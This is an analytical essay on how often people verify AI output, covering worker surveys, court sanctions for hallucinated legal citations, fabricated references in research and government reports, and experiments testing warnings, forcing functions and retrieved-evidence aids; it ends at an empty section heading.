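*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the figure as showing that 66% of employees rely on output without verifying it, but the figure counts people who have done so at some point, not people who generally do. The paper also cites an index by the consultancy EY, according to which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI content. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (Trade and Industry Development, 2026) reports on a survey of over 1,000 American workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder.

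| What people said | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They have relied on output without evaluating it, even if rarely | Employees, Gillespie and colleagues | 66% |
| They have done so at least sometimes | Employees, Gillespie and colleagues | 42% |
| They verify output most of the time or always | Employees, Gillespie and colleagues | About half |
| They regularly verify AI content | Users, EY, as cited by Ryser and colleagues | Under a third |
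| They rarely or only occasionally review output | Workers, Resume Now, as reported by Trade and Industry Development | 35% |

A writer can make most workers look careless or most look careful by choosing which row to cite. Someone who checks about half the time could fall outside both of the last two groups, and so count as a non-checker in EY's figure and a checker in Resume Now's. All the figures are shares of people rather than of outputs. The share of outputs that people check would depend mostly on the heaviest users.

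### What people expect to do and what they remember doing

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe CoSLR, an AI system they built to help with systematic literature reviews, which survey the research on a question using a documented method. At certain points, the system waits until a person has reviewed its draft. After a short trial, 22 of 63 participants (35%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking.

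With 63 participants, the true share in a similar population could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 47%. People who have used a system briefly may also behave differently once their names are on the review. Still, the result shows why a compulsory sign-off is weak evidence that someone checked. Someone who already trusts the summary can approve it without reading it, and the system would record the same approval as if they had read it. Such approvals would be much like those given without comment at the software company He and colleagues studied.

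O'Brien and colleagues asked scientists to recall one specific task, which leaves less room for overstatement than asking how often they check. Of the 506 accounts the team could classify, 23% mentioned inspecting the output, 19% reading the code, 9% using documentation or another reference, and 8% comparing the output with a known result. Two people had compared the answer with one from another AI tool. About half the accounts described a single kind of check.

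About 29% of the same scientists said they regularly used unit tests (automated tests of small parts of a program), but only 3% mentioned automated tests in these accounts. Some of the difference arises because the team counted only what people wrote. For example, a scientist who described looking at the finished graph didn't count as having run the code that drew it. Many of the tasks may also have been too small to justify a test.

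The scientists were asked how they had determined that the output was acceptable, which presupposes that they had checked it somehow. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of how scientists check, but they can't show how often scientists skip checking.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, March 2026) finds that people are more likely to skip checking AI output when nobody holds them accountable for monitoring it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites the paper as finding that service workers mainly neglect to validate AI content because "no one was paying attention to the errors", which can be mistaken for a finding about how often they neglect it. The paper reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees, so it doesn't show how often service workers check on an ordinary day.

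Le and Kunz also found that low accountability had a stronger effect when the task was complex or the workload heavy. Each reviewer at the software company had twice as many pull requests as before, so a vague rule about who must read what could have done more harm than it did earlier. This is a guess, because He et al. didn't measure accountability.

### Stakes and expertise

The figures also differ because people have different tasks in mind when they answer. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, with open questions about ChatGPT. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70% to 80% when the information has to be correct. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation, though more may do so without having mentioned it.

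This roughly follows the cost rule, and it makes any average hard to interpret. An office worker who accepts a summary of a routine meeting and a nurse who accepts a drug dose both count as having relied on output without evaluating it. Even a low rate of checking could be sensible if people skip mostly trivial outputs, but skipping the few that matter could be dangerous even when the overall rate is high. None of the surveys in the table separates trivial outputs from important ones.

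About two thirds of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they had come across a hallucination. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who reported a significant loss had never heard of hallucinations, and apparently lost trust when they saw the example in the survey. Participants reacted less strongly than Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's forecasters, perhaps because people can stop asking a chatbot about medicine and still use it for drafts.

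Expertise makes click logs in particular hard to interpret. If a chatbot wrongly says that the last descent on the Miyajima ropeway is at 17:30, a ropeway employee knows the time is wrong and has no reason to click the reference. A tourist may not click it either, because nothing looks wrong. The log records no click in both cases, although only the tourist is at risk of being misled. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people what they knew before they saw the answer.

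Inexperienced users would need outside checks most, but O'Brien and colleagues found little sign that they make more of them. Less experienced programmers rated the AI's ability above their own and more experienced ones rated it below, but both groups described nearly the same checks. In the Melbourne survey, employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement with its output, while those who knew more about AI reported more. Both results are self-reported, so confident people may also have rated their own checking more highly.

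## Unchecked AI output in courts, research and official reports

Court records contain some of the most detailed accounts of how everyone who handled a false AI output missed the error, and what happened to them as a result. Judges can question lawyers under oath, while surveys have to rely on what people say about their own checking. Any reader can look up the references in a research paper or an official report, although nobody testifies about how they got there.

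### Three rounds of AI review

In December 2024, Flycatcher Corp. sued a long list of businesses for trademark infringement in a New York federal court. Six months later Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of the defendants, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what followed in her February 2026 opinion, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

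Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found the errors within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman answered that he had lost access to a legal database and couldn't verify some of the citations. He also asked MacMull to check his next draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the court.

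Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply attributed a sentence to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 decision in which a New York judge fined two lawyers over cases that ChatGPT had made up. The sentence isn't in that decision. The court searched Google and found it in an article about the decision. In August Feldman filed another brief, which cited a nonexistent case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The volume and page numbers he gave lead to a criminal appeal and a dispute about pet stores. He meant a real *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited in an earlier letter to the same court.

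At a hearing that month, Feldman described under oath how he had prepared the first brief. He found cases through Google and ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal search tool with AI features. He then put the brief through a second AI program to check the citations, and ran it through AI once more after that. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

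Feldman suggested that the AI reviews had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla didn't believe him and concluded that AI had invented the cases and Feldman had never verified them. The three reviews either missed false citations that were already in the brief, which is a known weakness of using AI to check AI text, or added them, which can happen whenever a checking tool is also allowed to edit.

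He could have used Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of court decisions, at a bar association's library, but said he hadn't had time. At five minutes per citation (a guess), looking up all 60 would have taken five hours. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence, with damages to follow. According to *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the client's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit against the lawyer.

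The rule that a check is worth making when the loss it prevents outweighs the effort it takes assumes that the same person makes the effort and bears the loss. Here the lawyer saved the five hours, but the client lost the case. A lawyer who weighs only his own time and risk will check less than his client would want.

The default judgment is a poor guide to the penalty for a single careless brief, because Failla chose it largely because Feldman kept repeating the offense. He had filed false citations three times, twice after warnings. Failla made clear that she did not object to his using AI.

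She also let MacMull claim his fees. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the two rulings, he asked for $43,086.59 and she awarded him $38,877.59 in October 2026. She cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. At the approved rate of $575 an hour, the fees before the cut amount to about 73 hours, including the time MacMull spent on the claim itself. The February opinion shows that MacMull represented a co-defendant, although the summary at one point calls him the plaintiff's counsel.

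### A correction that kept the false claims

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, an order of 1 July by Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), describes how lawyers in a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees learned of errors in their brief within days but left many of them in the corrected version. The plaintiffs filed the brief on 22 January. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' counsel admitted using a generative AI tool, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed the corrected version.

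The correction removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the claims. For example, the brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that people entrusted with running an organisation almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. That principle appears nowhere in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. Removing the quotation marks made the false attribution harder to catch, because a reader could no longer search the decision for the exact words.

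When the defendants objected again, the plaintiffs' counsel insisted that the cases were real and complained that they should have raised the matter with him first. Will wrote in her order that false citations leave the parties nothing to negotiate. She had already ruled for his clients on the underlying dispute, so, unlike Affable, they did not lose their case over the brief.

The $2,500 fine that legal news sites reported in November 2026 came from this case. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, reports that Will fined the lawyer but did not penalise his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. The court's rules make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) explains why Will did not penalise the firm. It had barred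 unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and adopted a full policy in July 2025 that required an experienced lawyer to review AI output for accuracy. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training. Will wrote that the firm "did the right thing" and should not be penalised because one lawyer bypassed its controls.

That lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the lawyer was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to draft and condense arguments. According to Legal 500, he then handed the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without personally verifying the cases. He had led training on AI, so he must have known about hallucinated citations. The policy protected the firm from a fine but didn't keep the false claims out of the brief.

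### What a citation check has to cover

The quickest way to check a legal citation is to confirm that the case exists, and lawyers sometimes stop there. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes lawyers in another New York case, *Pennantia v. Rose Cay*, who had looked up every cited case in LexisNexis and confirmed that it was real and relevant, but had not compared the quotations with the opinions word for word.

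Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports how the company LawDistrict categorized 3,609 errors in court filings. The last column of the table adds the minimum check that would expose each kind of error.

| Error | Share of errors | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 53% | Looking up the citation |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | 20% | Searching the opinion for the words |
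| The case is real but the brief misdescribes it | 26% | Reading the opinion |

A lawyer who only checks that the cited cases exist would therefore miss nearly half of these errors. The true share is probably higher, because the breakdown includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a judge or opponent notices a nonexistent case more easily than a distorted one.

A brief can avoid these kinds of errors and still be useless. Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a document, apparently written by a chatbot, that a Washington state judge received from someone without a lawyer. The document cited and described the law accurately, but none of that law was relevant to the case.

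### Counting the cases

Most counts of AI errors in court come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 526 American cases for 2025 and 574 for the first half of 2026, according to Legal Reader. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases worldwide, according to an interview with Charlotin in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

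The quarterly totals for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools, but some of the decline may disappear as he adds more decisions. The software vendor Vaquill recorded 2,184 cases in the version updated on 10 October, and the database grew by 150 in the following six weeks. Only 117 of the database's cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The totals for the latest quarters will keep rising, though the fourth would need a great many late additions to match the first.

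Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes only cases in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than passing and found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes a few exceptions for cases in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed, and says that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI. Other trackers use different criteria. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected cases along with confirmed ones, and on that basis reached 100 British cases in October 2026.

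The number of recorded cases, $K$, is the product of three quantities:

$$K = F \times e \times g,$$

where $F$ is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, $e$ is the share of those filings that contain a hallucination, and $g$ is the share of these that a court notices and writes about. Only $K$ is known. Suppose that $F$ doubles in a year while better tools cut $e$ by a third. The count still rises by a third, and a newspaper could report a growing problem although each filing had become more reliable. A fall in $K$ is equally ambiguous, because judges may tire of writing about fake citations, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

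Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may well be right, given how many documents courts receive, but we can't confirm this from his database without an estimate of $F$. Law360 Pulse reports that filings in American federal courts by non-prisoners without a lawyer were 62% higher in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019, and that it is hard to tell how much of the extra work comes from AI.

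The same gap affects the figures on who makes the errors. LawDistrict found that people representing themselves accounted for 60% of the American cases. They accounted for 81% of the 295 cases in a separate Australian database, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*. These people may check less than lawyers do, or they may use chatbots for far more filings. Dividing each group's errors by its number of chatbot-assisted filings would separate the two explanations, but no one has counted those filings.

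Case reports also leave out every check that worked. If a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it before filing, there is no court record of it, so we can't use the reports to estimate what share of wrong outputs people accept. They are more useful for learning how checks fail. In *Leiske*, for instance, a partner left the checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and signed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

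### Invented references in research papers

Auditors of published research can calculate how often a problem occurs because they can start from all the papers in a collection instead of waiting for complaints. An audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 found fabricated references in 1 of every 277 papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, in early 2026. That was about ten times the 2023 rate of 1 in 2,828.

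These rates are far lower than 14 out of 60, and they are per paper, not per reference, so the share of false references is lower still. Assuming a typical paper has 40 references and each affected paper has one fake, about 1 reference in 11,000 is false. Feldman's brief is not typical of what happens when someone writes with AI.

When rates are this low, the result depends heavily on the method of detection. A real reference can be missing from an index because it is an old book, a local report or an article with a misspelled title. If a program that checked references against an index wrongly flagged one real reference in 10,000, and each paper had 40 references, it would flag about 1 paper in 250 even if every reference were real. That is more than the audit found. A credible audit therefore needs a further check on the references that a first search fails to find.

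If the auditors applied the same test to both years and papers had about as many references in each, false alarms can explain at most the 2023 rate of 1 in 2,828 papers flagged. Anything above that rate must have another cause. AI writing tools are the obvious candidate, but people also invented references before chatbots existed, and it is rarely possible to tell from a fake reference who or what produced it.

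The audit's rate of 1 in 277 covers all papers, whether or not their authors used AI. If half of them had used it for their references and all the fakes came from that half, the rate among AI users would be about 1 in 139. A search for nonexistent works also can't detect a real paper cited for something it doesn't contain, the equivalent of *Perconti*. The audit's figure is therefore closer to a lower limit on citation errors than to an estimate of all of them.

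### A consultancy report and a government report

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of its welfare compliance system by the consultancy Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The *Australian Financial Review* reported his findings. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, removed an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment, and had 127 references instead of 141. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected.

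In May 2025 the White House released a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again Commission. Reporters at the news site NOTUS looked up its more than 500 citations and found seven studies that did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the author of one, told them she hadn't written it. The *Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds, which is strong evidence that someone had used the software for at least part of the list. Officials described the problems as formatting errors, replaced the citations and said the substance had not changed.

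Both organisations kept their conclusions after removing some of the evidence cited for them. That can be legitimate, because a conclusion may rest on other sources or on the organisation's own analysis. But a reader can't tell whether the writers found support for a claim before making it or looked for it afterwards. Replacing a fake reference with a real one corrects the reference list, but someone still has to read the new source to check that it supports the claim.

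In each case, the discovery depended on someone outside the organisation who had the time and knowledge to check the sources. Rudge knew his colleague's field, and Keyes knew her own publications. Invented sources in a less prominent report, on a subject with fewer specialists, might have gone unnoticed for years.

### The airline's chatbot

A customer who relies on a company's chatbot is in a different position from a lawyer who signs a brief. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow such claims after travel. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused his claim.

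In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link in its chatbot's answer. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

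By the standard applied to the timetable and the ropeway, Moffatt skipped an easy check, because the authoritative source was one click away. But he was already on the operator's own site, and someone who has to check an operator's answer against another page by the same operator can reasonably ask which one is authoritative. The tribunal decided that people in that situation don't have to check. The experiments on chatbots that speak for an organisation hardly test whether people check less when they use one.

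The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the airline's chatbot may have worked quite differently from current ones. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology and would apply equally to a wrong sentence that an employee had typed into the website.

### Who owes the check

Feldman and Moffatt both relied on false output, but Feldman was punished and Moffatt was compensated. The rulings are consistent if the duty to check falls on whoever presents the output to others as true. By signing a brief, a lawyer certifies to the court that its legal claims rest on existing law, and Will held that the lawyer can't pass this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Air Canada presented its chatbot's answers to customers as its own information, whereas Moffatt didn't present them to anyone as true.

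The same rule also makes practical sense. When a journal or a government department looks up a reference before publication, later readers don't have to, and the authors usually know best what the source was supposed to show. If the checking is left to readers, a thousand people repeat the same search or, more probably, all assume that someone else has done it.

Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, extends the duty to check to the other side, arguing that lawyers can no longer assume their opponents' citations are accurate or even exist. Failla's fee award gives them a financial reason to check. Greenberg Traurig points out that paying the lawyer who catches hallucinations in effect gives that lawyer the job of policing the other side's filings. This is a valuable second line of defence, because an opponent gains from finding an error and has no loyalty to the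 draft. It works poorly as the only defence, because the opponent may have no lawyer and a research paper has no opponent. MacMull's 73 hours also cost far more than Feldman's library visit would have.

People without a lawyer are the hardest case for a strict rule. They sign their own filings, so they vouch for them, but they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Not knowing does not always excuse them. The Hindustan Times article recounts that Australia's Fair Work Commission ordered a former Aldi employee to pay A$1,230 in costs after he pursued a hopeless claim with AI-generated arguments. Court records are becoming easier to access. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the Free Law Project's free tools for comparing AI's legal work with court records. Anyone can use them to find out whether a case exists, but a person without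 legal training may still struggle to judge whether it supports the argument.

None of these rulings covers the company that makes a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI didn't run the ropeway on Miyajima and had no timetable of its own, so the reasoning in *Moffatt* doesn't easily apply to the couple who climbed Mount Misen. If the ropeway company's own chatbot had told them 17:30, they would still have had to walk down in the dark, but they would have had a much stronger claim.

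## Trials of ways to make people check

A firm can order its lawyers to check AI output, but a lawyer can bypass the rule, as one did in the Delaware case. Researchers have tried changing what people see or do while they use an AI system, for example by warning them, making them answer before they see the AI's answer, or putting the source next to the AI's answer.

Trials of ways to make people check AI output need to report under-reliance as well as over-reliance, because a warning could make people reject more output whether it is right or wrong. Some trials give people only false information, so they can't show whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious.

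### Warnings and lessons

A warning is the easiest remedy to try, but it seems to work only for some tasks. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. The article gives no percentages, so the size of the first effect is unclear. More checking also doesn't always mean fewer accepted errors.

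Some students told the researchers that they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit, which imitated a deadline. In the cost rule, a warning can raise a person's estimate of $p$, the chance of an error, but it does not reduce $c$, the time and effort of checking. A student who has seen a chatbot solve many problems correctly also has some reason to doubt a general warning that it is bad at them.

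Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested a warning on people who then read a misleading AI-written article. Across 1,223 participants, the warning lowered trust in AI text in general but didn't significantly weaken the article's influence on their reasoning. A short disclaimer like those platforms display had no effect. Correcting the article's claims afterwards helped, but someone has to find the errors first. According to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, a review by Blanchard and colleagues of chatbots that speak for an organisation also found that hallucination warnings had weak and mixed effects.

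Teaching people how an AI works doesn't necessarily stop them from accepting its mistakes. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school seniors maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. One group first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Students accepted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text made no significant difference to this rate. But students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations.

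A workshop did better in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a classroom trial in which students used a language model for a science task and could accept or replace suggested prompts. Students who had taken the workshop were about 15 percentage points less likely to accept a suggested prompt. When they accepted a vague one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other students. Both groups judged the model's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and this difference was larger among students who had taken the workshop. These results are encouraging, but asking the same model a follow-up question is not an independent check.

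Telling people to check leaves many errors in place. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It ‘Til You Make It* describes chemistry students who were explicitly told to verify and correct the references in essays they wrote with AI. Fabricated references remained in 49% of the reports. Students often spent more than an hour on the references, and some lost interest in using AI for later assignments. The study had no comparison group without the instructions, so we don't know how many fabricated references would have remained otherwise.

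### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can make it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

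In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The forcing designs made people choose an ingredient before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs, while people without any AI found it 49% of the time. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

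Over all questions, however, the two kinds of design came out level, with 56% right for the ordinary designs and 57% for the forcing ones. If forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the accuracy on those is

$$\frac{\text{overall accuracy} - 0.25 \times \text{accuracy when the AI was wrong}}{0.75},$$

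which gives 72% for the ordinary designs and 67% for the forcing ones. Under-reliance therefore rose from about 28% to about 33%. The inputs are rounded averages and the five-point difference could be chance, but it is the kind of side effect that a headline about reduced over-reliance leaves out.

Forcing also made the system less pleasant to use, and people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

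Current AI systems often produce a plan and a long draft, not just advice on a single decision such as choosing an ingredient. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from GPT-4o. Three of the five contained planted errors. Before commenting on the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

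Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the what-if group. Those two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. This comparison therefore does not fully support the paper's summary that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance".

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reports that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45). But it ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw averages. It also shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. The most likely explanation is that the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback and the paper labelled it as accurate. If so, looking for assumptions roughly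 doubled the odds of accurate feedback, and the exercise helped more than the first analysis suggests.

The exercises didn't measurably increase people's overall workload. In separate interviews with 12 people, the exercises often led participants to return to source documents they had skipped. One participant noticed that the plan relied on information the task had never supplied. Getting people to compare the output with something outside it is probably the most useful thing a forcing function can do. However, GPT-4o wrote both the output and the assumptions people had to consider, so it may have overlooked the same things in both.

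A chatbot can also force people to check. *Chat but Verify*, an online experiment with 477 people, used an assistant that spread misinformation and compared a cue to verify, a compulsory check and a voluntary one. People who acted on the option to verify found the information less credible. That was the right reaction to misinformation, but the experiment can't show whether they would have reacted the same way to true information.

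### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

Once people decide to check an answer, how well they can do it depends on the material they have. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of material. The researchers gave 162 people AI-generated answers about three conservation articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer, and a third saw an AI explanation of the answer.

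The results include the share of judgements that were correct and the share of answers people accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, those two figures are enough to work out over-reliance ($O$) and under-reliance ($U$):

$$\text{accepted} = 0.7(1-U) + 0.3\,O, \qquad \text{misjudged} = 0.7\,U + 0.3\,O.$$

The two reliance rows in the table come from these equations, and the rest are the reported averages.

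| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Rated usefulness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

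Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. They also rejected hardly any right answers, which offset those errors. An organisation that measured only accuracy would miss this difference and conclude that the three aids were about equally good.

The explanations were biased because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. Participants read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model that had produced the answers was justifying them. A model asked to look for errors might have done less damage, so the result doesn't show that all AI explanations are harmful.

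The paragraphs could contain only what was in the article, so if the AI said that a study done in Scotland took place in Alberta, no paragraph would support Alberta. The reader had to find the location and compare it with the AI's answer. An aid helps people detect errors when it shows them the evidence and leaves the comparison to them, while one that supplies a conclusion mostly makes them more likely to accept the AI's answer. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation, in which machines that gather information cause fewer problems than machines that recommend decisions. It also fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could see the AI's route run through a wall.

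Short passages may leave out the sentence that would confirm a right answer, and a careful reader will then reject the answer. For simple answers such as a location, the kind of aid made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, readers were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation, and perhaps than with the passages. Three extracts may therefore be enough to check a closing time but not a summary of a long accessibility policy.

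This trial measured how well people judge an answer after opening the material, not how often they open it. The analysis dropped articles on which participants had hardly used their aid. Low click rates on chatbot references suggest that many people never open the material in ordinary use.

Another option is to have the AI argue both sides. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers to a question. When the model's own guess was wrong, they were more accurate than participants who didn't see the arguments. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested in another trial.

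### Wording that admits doubt

A chatbot can also warn about a single answer by saying it is unsure. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lowered trust in the AI and increased people's accuracy.

Whether that carries over to other systems depends on how much more often they hedge on wrong answers than on right ones. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 departure times, five of them wrong, and hedges on four of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. About 30% of the hedged times are then wrong, compared with about 1.2% of the rest, so a traveller can catch most of the errors by checking only the 13 or 14 hedged times. If the chatbot hedges on every answer, or at random, the hedges don't help the traveller decide which times to check.

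A permanent disclaimer under the chat window hedges every answer, which may be why disclaimers have so little effect. Hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers also have a drawback, since people may assume that any answer without one is correct. In the example, one wrong time still has no hedge.

In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that displayed the AI's percentage confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. They grouped it with the ordinary designs, where people followed 64% of the wrong suggestions, so showing the AI's confidence was evidently not enough to make most people reconsider.

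### Questions instead of answers

In all these remedies, the AI still supplies the answer. A chatbot could instead ask questions that help people work it out, which might make them better at judging answers alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks to test whether talking to a chatbot taught them to recognise fake news. In each of three sessions, participants judged news headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated. They discussed each item with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged new items alone.

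Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points while the chatbot was helping. On new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of that decline was on fabricated items. The week 0 figure comes from the end of the first session, after people had already used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents the decline as a fall from before the study began.

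People's scores on the judgements they made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill. These fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance. People seem to have partly recovered between sessions, so tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot may explain much of the larger drop. The trial also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that people learned anything, but only weak evidence that they lost a skill. About a quarter nevertheless came to believe the chatbot had taught them something.

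Rani and colleagues had removed the six news items that their system misjudged in testing, so following the chatbot was nearly always correct and the study doesn't measure over-reliance. People changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong judgement, and kept their judgement in 99% of those they began with a right one.

MIT News reports the team's conclusion that a chatbot can act "as a coach, versus as a crutch", depending on whether it asks questions or gives answers. The idea is plausible, but the trial didn't randomly assign anyone to a chatbot that asked questions. Instead, the researchers had a language model label 21 conversational strategies in the transcripts, then looked for correlations with accuracy on fabricated items. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation ($r = -0.18$) and higher accuracy afterwards ($r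 = 0.29$, $p = 0.047$). With that many strategies, at least one correlation this strong could easily arise by chance.

Guiding questions had an even stronger correlation, 0.46, with accuracy before the conversation, so perhaps the chatbot asked more of them when people were already good at the task. People whom the chatbot asked about their confidence did worse afterwards ($r = -0.42$). Valdemar Danry, one of the lead researchers, told MIT News that the choice between asking and telling is "very much a trade-off between speed and effort". Guiding questions might be useful to a student learning to judge sources, but not to a traveller who wants the time of the last ropeway.

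### The remedies compared

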